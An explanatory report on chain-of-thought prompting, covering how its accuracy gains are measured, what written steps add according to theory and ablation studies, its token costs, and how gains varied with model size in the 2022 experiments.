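# Chain-of-thought prompting: its effect on accuracy and output length across model sizes

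## What chain-of-thought prompting is and how its effect is measured

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before its final answer. It requires no further training. The user changes only the prompt, either by including a few problems with worked solutions or by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step." Google researchers named the technique in 2022, when it sharply raised the accuracy of very large models on multi-step problems but tended to lower that of small ones. It also makes replies longer, often many times longer, which raises their cost because developers charge for models roughly by the word. Accuracy alone is therefore an incomplete measure of the technique's effect.

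### How a model writes, and what a prompt changes

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the number 1854, which can be two tokens, "185" and "4". To write a reply, the program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text, until it picks a special token that means "stop". A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 runs. Each run reads everything that came before it, so the model can read a subtotal it wrote at token 30 when it produces token 31.

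A model's parameters are the numbers it uses to turn text into probabilities. They are set during training, and prompting doesn't change them. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. In this report, small models have under 10 billion, mid-sized models have 10 to 100 billion, and large models have more than 100 billion. Some recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they need two figures. For example, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested a Mistral model with 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active per token in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. It counts as large, though it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a mid-sized model.

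The prompt is the text that the user supplies. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, call a prompt few-shot if it contains a few solved examples of the task, and zero-shot if it contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. Each solved example is called an exemplar. Exemplars don't change the model's parameters. They are part of the text that the model continues, and if that text opens with several questions and answers in one style, the model tends to continue in that style.

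*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. Its exemplar asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The model must then answer a new question: a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have? In the ordinary few-shot prompt, the exemplar's answer states only that Roger has 11 balls. The model copies this format and answers 27, which is wrong. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the exemplar's answer first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer, 9.

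The reply of 27 is a direct answer, one without written steps. Nothing about the model or the question differs between the two cases, only the worked lines in the exemplar. In their actual experiments Wei and colleagues wrote eight such exemplars by hand, without tuning the wording, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths problems. (The fifth was multiple choice and got four exemplars of its own.)

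Kojima and colleagues then found that the exemplars were optional. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. The same sentence worked for arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about dates, whereas exemplars worked less well when they showed a different type of question from the one being asked.

### From trained steps to prompted ones

Researchers were training models to write out their reasoning before chain-of-thought prompting existed. Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale, and trained a model to produce the rationale and then choose among five options. It chose correctly 36.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. More conventional models also learned to write rationales but stayed between 20% and 21%, so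 written steps alone were not enough in 2017. The better model also had built-in operations, such as addition and division, that it could use as it wrote.

By 2021 the models were far bigger. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on solutions that people had written out in plain language. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% when trained on these solutions and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting would fail a year later on models of about this size. Some of the 15.4-point difference presumably comes from the calculator that did the sums in the written solutions, since a bare answer has no sums.

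Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, gave their models a "scratchpad", a space to write intermediate results before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and then the answer, 86. Most of these models learned the format through training, but Nye and colleagues also tested it on a 137-billion-parameter model with four exemplars and no training. That model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

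Getting a model to work in steps was therefore not quite new in 2022. Wei and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead of formal notation, tried the method on a much wider range of problems, and dropped the training. The last change mattered in practice because writing a large set of good solutions for training takes much more work than writing eight for a prompt.

### One evaluation from prompt to subtraction

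Researchers measure the effect by running the same model twice on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), once with chain-of-thought prompting and once with direct answers. Several details of a run can change the result. The zero-shot procedure of Kojima and colleagues illustrates each stage of a run.

1. Prompt. The question goes in, followed by "Let's think step by step."
2. Decoding. The model's probabilities have to become actual text. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so that a rerun should give the same reply. The alternative is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. When Ariel and colleagues reran five models that way on competition maths, the effect of chain-of-thought prompting changed by less than a point.
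3. Extraction. The answer sits somewhere in a paragraph of working, and software has to find it. Kojima and colleagues sent the whole text back to the model with a second prompt, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that followed. A reply of "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.
4. Scoring. The software compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. It ignores the steps, so a faulty argument that lands on the right number scores as correct.
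5. Subtraction. Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model got right, and the gain is the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points:

Gain = accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting − accuracy with direct answers

Kojima and colleagues reported these figures for one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Prompt | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Gain |
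|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4% | 40.7% | 30.3 points |
| Few-shot, eight exemplars | 15.6% | 48.7% | 33.1 points |

The higher a model's accuracy with direct answers, the fewer points it can gain from chain-of-thought prompting. A model that already gets 95% of the questions right can gain at most 5 points.

Extraction and scoring distort the measured effect most when they treat the two conditions differently. Ariel and colleagues asked for every final answer inside a box and scored each reply twice, once counting only boxed answers and once also accepting a right answer outside the box. A 125-billion-parameter Qwen model, asked for direct answers on GSM8K, left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies. Strict scoring counts all of those replies as wrong, so the model appears to gain enormously from writing out steps, largely because its direct answers lacked the box. Human raters checked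 a sample of 215 replies that only the lenient scoring had accepted, and judged 98.1% of them correct.

### The trouble with direct answers

The subtraction also assumes that the model gave its direct answers without writing out its working. Researchers usually just ask for the answer alone, which Ariel and colleagues call the requested baseline, but many current models write out their working anyway. In the stricter forced baseline, the researcher writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off a few tokens later. Ariel and colleagues used a limit of 16 tokens in most of their tests.

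One of their examples shows how much the two can differ. Someone called Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3, and the model has to supply the number to multiply by, which is 3/2. With chain-of-thought prompting, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in 218 tokens. When told to give only the final answer, it explained reciprocals in 84 tokens and was again correct. When forced to do so, it produced "10 × 3/2" in 12 tokens, which is wrong. On this question, chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy over the forced answer but not over the requested one.

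Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer. The forced baseline isn't the only valid one, because starting a model's reply and stopping it short can disturb some models in ways unrelated to reasoning. A company that plans to ask its model for short answers also wants to know the gain over asking. But a reported gain is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

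### Counting the tokens

For Remmy's question, the correct stepwise reply was also 206 tokens longer than the forced one. The model runs once for each token it writes, so a longer reply takes more computation, costs more and usually means a longer wait. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Exemplars add input tokens to every prompt, and written steps are charged at the higher output rate.

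A convenient way to join the two quantities is to divide the output tokens that chain-of-thought prompting adds by the number of correct answers it adds. Suppose it adds 200 tokens per question and gains 30 points. Over 100 questions that makes 20,000 extra tokens for 30 more correct answers, or about 670 tokens each, which at GPT-6 Astra's price is a little over three cents. If the gain is 3 points, the same tokens come to about 6,700 per additional correct answer, or 33 cents. Whether 33 cents is too much depends entirely on what a correct answer is worth to whoever is paying. (With a gain of zero or less, the ratio has no useful meaning: the tokens bought nothing.)

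Sprague and colleagues argue that comparing accuracy alone overstates the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, because it uses more computing than the method it is compared with. A fair comparison would give both methods the same computing budget. The other method could use the extra computing to, for example, answer the question under several different prompts and combine the results. Few published comparisons match budgets in this way.

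### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions account for most of the evidence.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues had people write them, and reckoned that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one.
- MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, from prealgebra to precalculus. They are what remained of a larger test set after Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had moved 4,500 of its problems into their training data.
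- BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks, among them logical deduction, following directions and spotting sarcasm. Guessing does rather well on it: *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a successor, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), counts eight tasks with only two possible answers and five more with at most five.
- MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects, and mostly tests knowledge.
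- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for anyone outside the field.

### Prompting a model to reason and training it to

Chain-of-thought prompting changes the text a model reads. A developer can also change the model's parameters by training it to write a long chain of thought even when the prompt doesn't ask for one, which produces a reasoning model. Some reasoning models let users turn this behaviour on or off. Anthropic has it on by default in Claude Opus 5, for example, and lets users turn it off except at the two highest effort settings.

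The two approaches overlap more than their definitions suggest. Developers now use a lot of step-by-step material in the later training of ordinary chat models too, and Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems. Such a model may do this whether or not the prompt includes "Let's think step by step."

Readers may never see a reasoning model's steps. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, the company hides the raw reasoning tokens but bills them as output, and a single reply can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning, leaving 162 for the reply itself.

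## How written steps help a model reach the answer

A language model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it produces each token. The best-understood reason written steps help is that the model can build on what it has already written. Theorists have proved what such steps allow a model with ideal parameters to do, but a real model may be unable to use steps that would help it in principle. To test what the steps contribute in practice, researchers have replaced them with bare equations, rows of dots or padded prose and measured how much of the accuracy gain remained.

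### A fixed number of layers per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then reworks the result. The top layer's output is used to compute the probabilities for the next token. The designers fix the number of layers in advance. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and uses each one once per token, whether the question is easy or hard.

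Each layer can use only what the layer below it has produced. Layer 10 can use layer 9's results for any earlier token, but not layer 20's. Suppose a calculation has 50 operations, each of which takes one layer and needs the result of the one before. A 32-layer model can't finish it before writing its first token. Adding words to the question wouldn't help, because extra tokens let the model do more operations in parallel but don't add layers.

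Writing a token gets round this limit. The model picks the token from the top layer's output, and the token enters the bottom layer on the next run, so a result that needed all 32 layers is now available to layer 1. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. However, only the token returns to the bottom layer. If the model writes "6", layer 1 can use the 6, but anything else the model worked out remains available only to the higher layers.

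### A coin, one flip at a time

Wei and colleagues used a puzzle that is easy to work by hand. A coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. With five people, the written steps could look like this:

| Event | State written down |
|---|---|
| Start | heads |
| Ana flips | tails |
| Ben does not flip | tails |
| Chloe flips | heads |
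| Dev flips | tails |
| Ella does not flip | tails |

The coin is no longer heads up, so the answer is no. Each row depends only on the state in the row above and one person's action, which gives four possible cases (heads or tails, flip or no flip). With fifty people there would be more rows, but none would be harder. To answer directly, the model has to process everyone's actions in a single pass through its layers.

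Each question in the main 2022 test involved two people. LaMDA 137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, got 49.0% of them right with direct answers, about the same as guessing, and 99.6% with chain-of-thought prompting.

The coin is a slightly misleading example, though, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. A model can count them all at once and check whether the total is odd. Wei and colleagues solved the puzzle by counting in their own exemplar, and PaLM 540B, a larger Google model, could answer the two-person questions without writing anything first. A better example of a task where the steps must be followed in order is tracking a ball under one of five cups as someone swaps the cups around. The order of the swaps matters there, so counting them isn't enough to find the ball.

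### What the theorems prove

Three groups of theorists have worked out which problems a transformer can solve with and without written steps. In this work, a transformer solves a problem only if it gives the right answer for every possible input, of any length.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, started with basic arithmetic and equations. *Do Efficient Transformers Really Save Computation?* (2024) reuses their arithmetic task and spells out the written format. All sums use remainders after division by some fixed number. At each step the model evaluates the leftmost pair of numbers that is ready, then copies out the rest of the expression after an equals sign. With remainders after division by 7, for example:

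(3 + 5) × 2 − 4 = 1 × 2 − 4 = 2 − 4 = 5

In arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7, 3 + 5 is 1 and −2 is 5. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a bounded number of layers can't evaluate such expressions directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the expression's length. A transformer of constant size can evaluate them if it writes out the derivation. They proved that written steps also suffice for dynamic programming, a family of methods that breaks a large problem into smaller ones and reuses their results.

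Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps. The answer for an input of n tokens is roughly this:

| Steps written | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can settle | Is the number of flips odd? |
| About log n | Little more, if anything | None known |
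| About n | Any task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states | Where is the ball after n swaps of five cups? |
| About n² | Some searches through networks | Is there a route from A to B along one-way streets? |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of n | Solving systems of linear equations |

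Behind the table is a pair of inclusions. Write TIME(t) for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens before its answer. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half holds because a transformer can simulate the machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The right half holds because the machine can also simulate the transformer, though this takes some extra time. If t is a power of n, then t² + n² also grows no faster than a power of n, so the two bounds match and the description in the last row is exact.

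However, taking many steps is expensive. For a question of 1,000 tokens, n² steps would mean a million output tokens, which would cost $50 at GPT-6 Astra's price.

Li and colleagues explain why writing out a very short chain hardly helps a sufficiently wide model. If a chain has log₂ n tokens and each is either 0 or 1, only n different chains are possible. The model could try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one.

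Li and colleagues' main theorem is that a transformer can use T written tokens to carry out any logical circuit with T gates, where a gate is a single AND, OR or NOT. Each token records the output of one gate. For example, a circuit might negate its first input and combine the result with the second input by AND. Given the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 (NOT 0) and then 1 (1 AND 1). To write each token, the model uses attention to fetch the values the gate needs, and the small network in the layer computes the output. However, each input length needs its own transformer, because the construction stores the circuit's instructions in the numbers that encode each token's position.

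These proofs idealise the model somewhat. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that gives each earlier token either no weight or an equal share, and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. They also let the numbers inside the model become more precise as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, which is closer to real models with their 16- or 32-bit numbers. Under that restriction, a model that answers directly can't even solve the coin puzzle once the list of people is long enough. That result is unconditional, but the limits on arithmetic and on the five cups depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

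Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on the five-cup task. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking a cup at random. Models that wrote the position after each swap could solve the task. A third group was trained to predict the same intermediate positions but couldn't read them back when working out the next one. This group also did poorly, which suggests that the second group didn't succeed just because its training data contained more information.

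### What a proof of possibility leaves open

None of this guarantees that a particular model will benefit from writing steps. The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA models of several sizes the same coin-flip exemplars, which lay out the entire procedure, so a model only has to repeat it with new names. The 137-billion-parameter model got 99.6% right, but the 8-billion-parameter model got 55.5%, barely better than guessing. The theorems give no reason to expect this difference on such a short task.

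The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a GSM8K problem is short. Its few operations should fit into the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, even if each operation needs several layers. Tracking the five cups is also manageable at any realistic length, because a model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, getting through 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. Yet Llama 3.1 8B scores 9% on GSM8K with direct answers and 85% with chain-of-thought prompting (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*).

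A shortage of layers probably can't explain a gap of that size on its own. It seems more likely that the model has learned to reach the answer through written steps but not in a single pass. Written solutions are common in the text that models learn from, and each line follows from the one before by a small, familiar step. Similarly, the transformers that Feng and colleagues trained never learned to predict the answers directly, but learned to produce correct step-by-step solutions after seeing enough examples.

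### Equations, dots and late explanations

Wei and colleagues tried three substitutes for the written steps, each meant to isolate one possible reason for the gain. The percentages are for LaMDA 137B. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems, many needing only one or two operations.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 6.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
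| Steps, then the answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 99.6% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 50.7% |
| The answer, then steps | 6.1% | 43.6% | 50.2% |

On GSM8K, only writing out the full steps helped. It raised accuracy by 7.8 points to 14.3%, which is still poor. The gain is well outside the noise, because scores moved by less than half a point when Wei and colleagues shuffled the order of the exemplars.

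The equation was a test of whether the prose is just decoration around the maths. On MAWPS the equation alone recovered about half of the gain, and on GSM8K it recovered nothing. Wei and colleagues think that the wording of GSM8K questions is too involved for the model to turn into an equation in one go. In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With full steps it first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, and then that 4 and 5 make 9. (The bad equation multiplies minutes by a percentage, but by a fluke it also comes to 9 when evaluated properly. LaMDA got the sum wrong as well.)

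One experiment put the reasoning steps after the answer, where the model couldn't use them to produce it. This tested whether the reasoning in the prompt's examples helps merely by bringing out relevant knowledge, in which case the order shouldn't matter much. With the steps at the end, the gain disappeared on both sets of word problems and on the coin-flip task.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains from GSM8K questions that LaMDA had answered correctly. The reasoning was sound in all but one or two. In the clearest exception, the problem was to find how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go indoors. The model worked out that 12 swam and 12 went indoors, then answered 12 without doing the subtraction. If the content of the steps had been irrelevant, correct answers from faulty reasoning should have been much more common.

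### Filler tokens

Having the model write dots before its answer tested whether extra computation alone would help. The dots made no difference to accuracy on GSM8K. Li and colleagues' account of depth explains why. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer.

Meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, give a model more room to compute in parallel, and some models can learn to use it. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reviews two studies of this from 2024. Pfau and colleagues found that filler tokens can help on algorithmic tasks, but that models need detailed supervision to learn to use them. Goyal and colleagues found that special "pause" tokens improved performance in models whose original training had included them.

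The 2022 test involved no training with dots and used only one dot for each character in the equation that would solve the problem. For 5 + 2 × 3, that is at most nine dots, while a written solution takes several times as many tokens. The test therefore shows that a short row of dots was no substitute for written steps in LaMDA, but not whether a different model could benefit from a longer row.

### Does a longer chain help if the steps are the same?

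Other evidence seems to favour length. Wang and Reid cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, who made the steps in the exemplars longer and saw accuracy rise on eight benchmarks. Even exemplars with wrong reasoning worked if they were long enough. Content could still matter, because an exemplar mainly shows the model what kind of text to produce. A model can copy the layout of a faulty solution and still do its own sums correctly. Jin and colleagues lengthened the steps with phrases such as "Read the question again", which may prompt useful work as well as add length.

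Wang and Reid therefore left out the exemplars and compared the chains themselves. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and looked for pairs of replies by the same model that followed the same plan but in which one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers blanked out. Matching the plans matters because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly, which makes length look harmful in a simple comparison of long and short replies.

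When replies followed the same plan, their length made almost no difference to accuracy on MATH-500. Across 13 reasoning models from various developers, longer replies were 0.5 points less accurate than shorter ones, but for five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models they were 1.9 points more accurate. For five models not trained to reason at length, longer replies were 0.4 points more accurate, but 2.4 points less accurate when a second judge decided which plans matched, so it is unclear whether length helped or hurt. Some individual models gained more on the easier GSM8K questions. The largest gain Wang and Reid highlight is 7.9 points, for Mistral 7B.

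Among the paired replies, longer ones that beat their shorter partners added restatement or elaboration no more often than longer ones that lost. The winners more often added a check of a result, both in the DeepSeek family and in the other reasoning models.

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote chains into terse and wordy versions of the same steps and had four models of 4 to 32 billion parameters finish the answer. Accuracy was usually 1 to 4 points higher with the wordy version than with the terse one. When they replaced every number with a placeholder, this advantage grew to a median of about three times its former size on four sets of arithmetic problems. Filler of the same length but without reasoning gave none of this advantage.

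The second experiment is weaker evidence. Wang and Reid report that the wordy version came out ahead in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but they count a combination if either of two methods for checking that the steps matched gives a positive result. Only one method was available for 12 of the combinations. If each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, and the methods were independent, about 21 combinations would still count. The rewritten chains were also unlike what the models would have produced themselves. In a pilot test of 335 wordy rewrites, the model's own first token differed from the rewrite's every time.

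Both experiments compare longer chains with shorter ones that still contain the steps, so they are evidence that padding adds little once the steps are there. The evidence that the steps themselves matter comes mainly from comparisons with direct answers, such as the 2022 tests.

### Changing one hidden state

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether a direct prompt could lead to the same answers as a written chain if the model started from a slightly different hidden state. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks: GSM8K, StrategyQA (a set of yes-or-no questions), and most of BIG-Bench Hard.

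1. They had the model write a chain of thought and saved its hidden state at every token, at a layer near the top of the stack (layer 29 of 32 in Llama).
2. They gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with one of the saved states. They repeated this for each saved state. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". In Llama about 17% of the states were recovering.
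3. They averaged the recovering states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the result of the subtraction gave them a direction in that space.
4. They ran the direct prompt once more and rotated the hidden state at its last token to point in that direction, without changing the arrow's length. The model then generated its reply as usual.

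| Mean over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens written | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct prompt, rotated state | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |

A single rotation beat the written chains by 16 points in Llama and 9 or 10 in Qwen, with about a tenth of the tokens. However, the procedure can't be used to answer new questions, because labelling a state as recovering requires comparing the model's reply with the answer key. It also takes far more computation than it saves, since the model has to write the whole chain and then answer the question again for every token in it, roughly 185 times per question for Llama. Mehrafarin and Konstas have shown that a suitable direction exists for most questions, but they leave finding it without the key to future work.

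Their own attempts to do without the key failed. Using each task's average direction for all its questions gave Llama a mean accuracy of 46%, the same as with no rotation. Training a simple model to predict the direction from the direct prompt brought no improvement either.

The answer key may also contribute more to the results than the averages suggest. On a true-or-false question, averaging the states that lead to the right word is close to choosing that word. Llama scored 100% on one such task, evaluating logical expressions like "not True and False", and wrote only three tokens per question. When Mehrafarin and Konstas instead rotated the state towards the average of the failed states, Llama scored 7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so that average probably pointed towards the wrong answer, unless a large share of the replies contained no readable answer.

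Arithmetic is harder to explain this way, because the rotated model went back to writing steps. In one GSM8K question, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. With the direct prompt, Llama answered 121, apparently because it added the whole $100. After the rotation, it wrote that it should add $21 and $50, and got $71. Even the direction averaged over the whole task raised Llama's GSM8K score from 9% to 32%, perhaps because it made the model more likely to write out its working. With a separate direction for each question, Llama scored 86% and wrote 39 tokens on average, compared with 85% and 179 tokens for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

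## Accuracy gains by model size in the first experiments

In experiments that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022, chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy on most tasks for models with 62 and 68 billion parameters, and on a few tasks for one with 8 billion. It lowered accuracy on some tasks for two of the largest models. Wei and colleagues concluded that a model needed about 100 billion parameters to benefit, but their results don't support so definite a figure.

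### The models and the prompts

Wei and colleagues tested three families of models, each made up of similar models of different sizes. Google's LaMDA came in five sizes, from 420 million to 137 billion parameters, and its PaLM in three, from 8 billion to 540 billion. The third family was four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which presumably ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, though OpenAI hadn't published their sizes. They also tested UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, and Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model of unknown size.

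Wei and colleagues gave every model the same hand-written exemplars, eight for most of the maths benchmarks, and used greedy decoding. For LaMDA, they averaged the scores over five orders of the exemplars.

Accuracy depended on how the exemplars were worded but hardly at all on their order. LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% on GSM8K with the original exemplars, 17.6% when a colleague wrote the steps for the same eight problems, and 11.1% when the steps were deliberately terse. All three scores are well above the 6.5% it scored with direct answers. Still, a gain of two or three points could easily have been a few points larger or smaller if someone else had written the prompt.

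### Results on GSM8K

| Model | Parameters | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
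| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 |
| Codex | unknown | 19.7% | 63.1% | +43.4 |

When models answered directly, accuracy rose little with size. PaLM 540B scored only 13 points higher than PaLM 8B, despite having nearly 70 times as many parameters. With chain-of-thought prompting, the difference was almost 53 points, and PaLM 540B slightly beat the 55% that Cobbe and colleagues had reached by training GPT-3 on thousands of solutions and adding a second model to check its work.

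All seven small models lost accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting. The table leaves out four of them, the two smallest versions each of LaMDA and GPT-3, which lost 1.7 to 2.2 points. The losses look small mainly because these models answered few questions correctly even without chain-of-thought prompting. PaLM 8B's drop of 0.8 points is about 11 of the 1,319 questions and could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all seven models lost accuracy.

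Small models lost much more accuracy on tasks where they had scored respectably by guessing. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the smallest GPT-3 fell from 20.6% to 0.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so nearly all of its replies probably contained no readable answer, which makes such scores a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

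### The 100-billion threshold

The figure of 100 billion parameters comes from the first version of Wei and colleagues' paper, in which they compared model sizes only for LaMDA. It was a reasonable reading of LaMDA's results on GSM8K, where the gain was small at 68 billion parameters and clearer at 137 billion. Wei and colleagues added PaLM, GPT-3, UL2 and Codex in later versions but kept the figure.

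PaLM 62B is the clearest counterexample. It gained 20.3 points on GSM8K, more than twice as much as LaMDA 137B, which is over twice its size. The next table shows the gains of five models with fewer than 100 billion parameters on a wider range of tasks. MultiArith consists of word problems that take several operations. CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions with five answer options. In Date Understanding, the model works out a date from a description, and in Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible.

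| Gain in points | LaMDA 8B | PaLM 8B | UL2 20B | PaLM 62B | LaMDA 68B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.6 | −0.8 | +0.3 | +20.3 | +2.5 |
| MultiArith | −2.8 | +11.6 | +5.7 | +66.4 | +23.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.3 | +5.1 | +17.2 | +2.7 | +7.1 |
| StrategyQA | −7.3 | −2.1 | −5.7 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Date Understanding | −4.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +14.9 | +3.1 |
| Sports Understanding | +2.1 | +20.1 | +7.4 | +21.5 | +22.3 |

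Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 62B's accuracy on MultiArith from 7.3% to 73.7%, a gain of 66.4 points. PaLM 540B gained less, 52.5 points, because it already got 42.2% right with direct answers. LaMDA 68B gained 23.7 points.

The two models with 8 billion parameters differ as well. PaLM 8B gained 20.1 points on sports and 11.6 on MultiArith, while LaMDA 8B gained next to nothing on the first and lost accuracy on the second. Across the five main sets of maths problems, PaLM 8B gained on four. The six small versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 were tried on the same five sets, which makes 30 comparisons, and came out ahead in one of them, by 0.2 points. So how a developer had built a model mattered, and not only how big it was. (Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of the same size, gains 76 points on GSM8K.)

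Some gains in small models are not meaningful because accuracy remains below chance. GPT-3 1.3B rose from 0.0% to 26.9% on Sports Understanding, where guessing would give about 50%. The gains were real for PaLM 8B, which reached 75.2% on the same task, and for UL2, which rose from 34.2% to 51.4% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give 20%.

Harder problems also required larger models. In one test, models had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk". The exemplars all used two-word names. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 62B got about 85% of two-word names right, but only 59.6% of three-word names and 13.4% of four-word names. PaLM 540B got about 99%, 94.8% and 63.0%. Testing only four-word names would therefore have placed the threshold at a much larger model size than testing only two-word names.

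Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call a prompting technique emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Their text repeats the figure of about 100 billion parameters, but their table of thresholds gives 68 billion for LaMDA on maths word problems and 62 billion for PaLM on StrategyQA. They caution that the size at which an ability first appears isn't fixed, and that better training data might lower it.

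The paper's table also gives the number of arithmetic operations used in training, another measure of scale. By this measure, PaLM 62B (2.9 × 10²³) and the original GPT-3 175B (3.1 × 10²³) were about equal, while LaMDA 68B used only 1.3 × 10²³. The gap between PaLM 62B and LaMDA 68B may partly explain why PaLM 62B gained so much more on GSM8K, and it makes PaLM 62B look less like an exception. But a threshold stated in training operations would still have to vary with the task.

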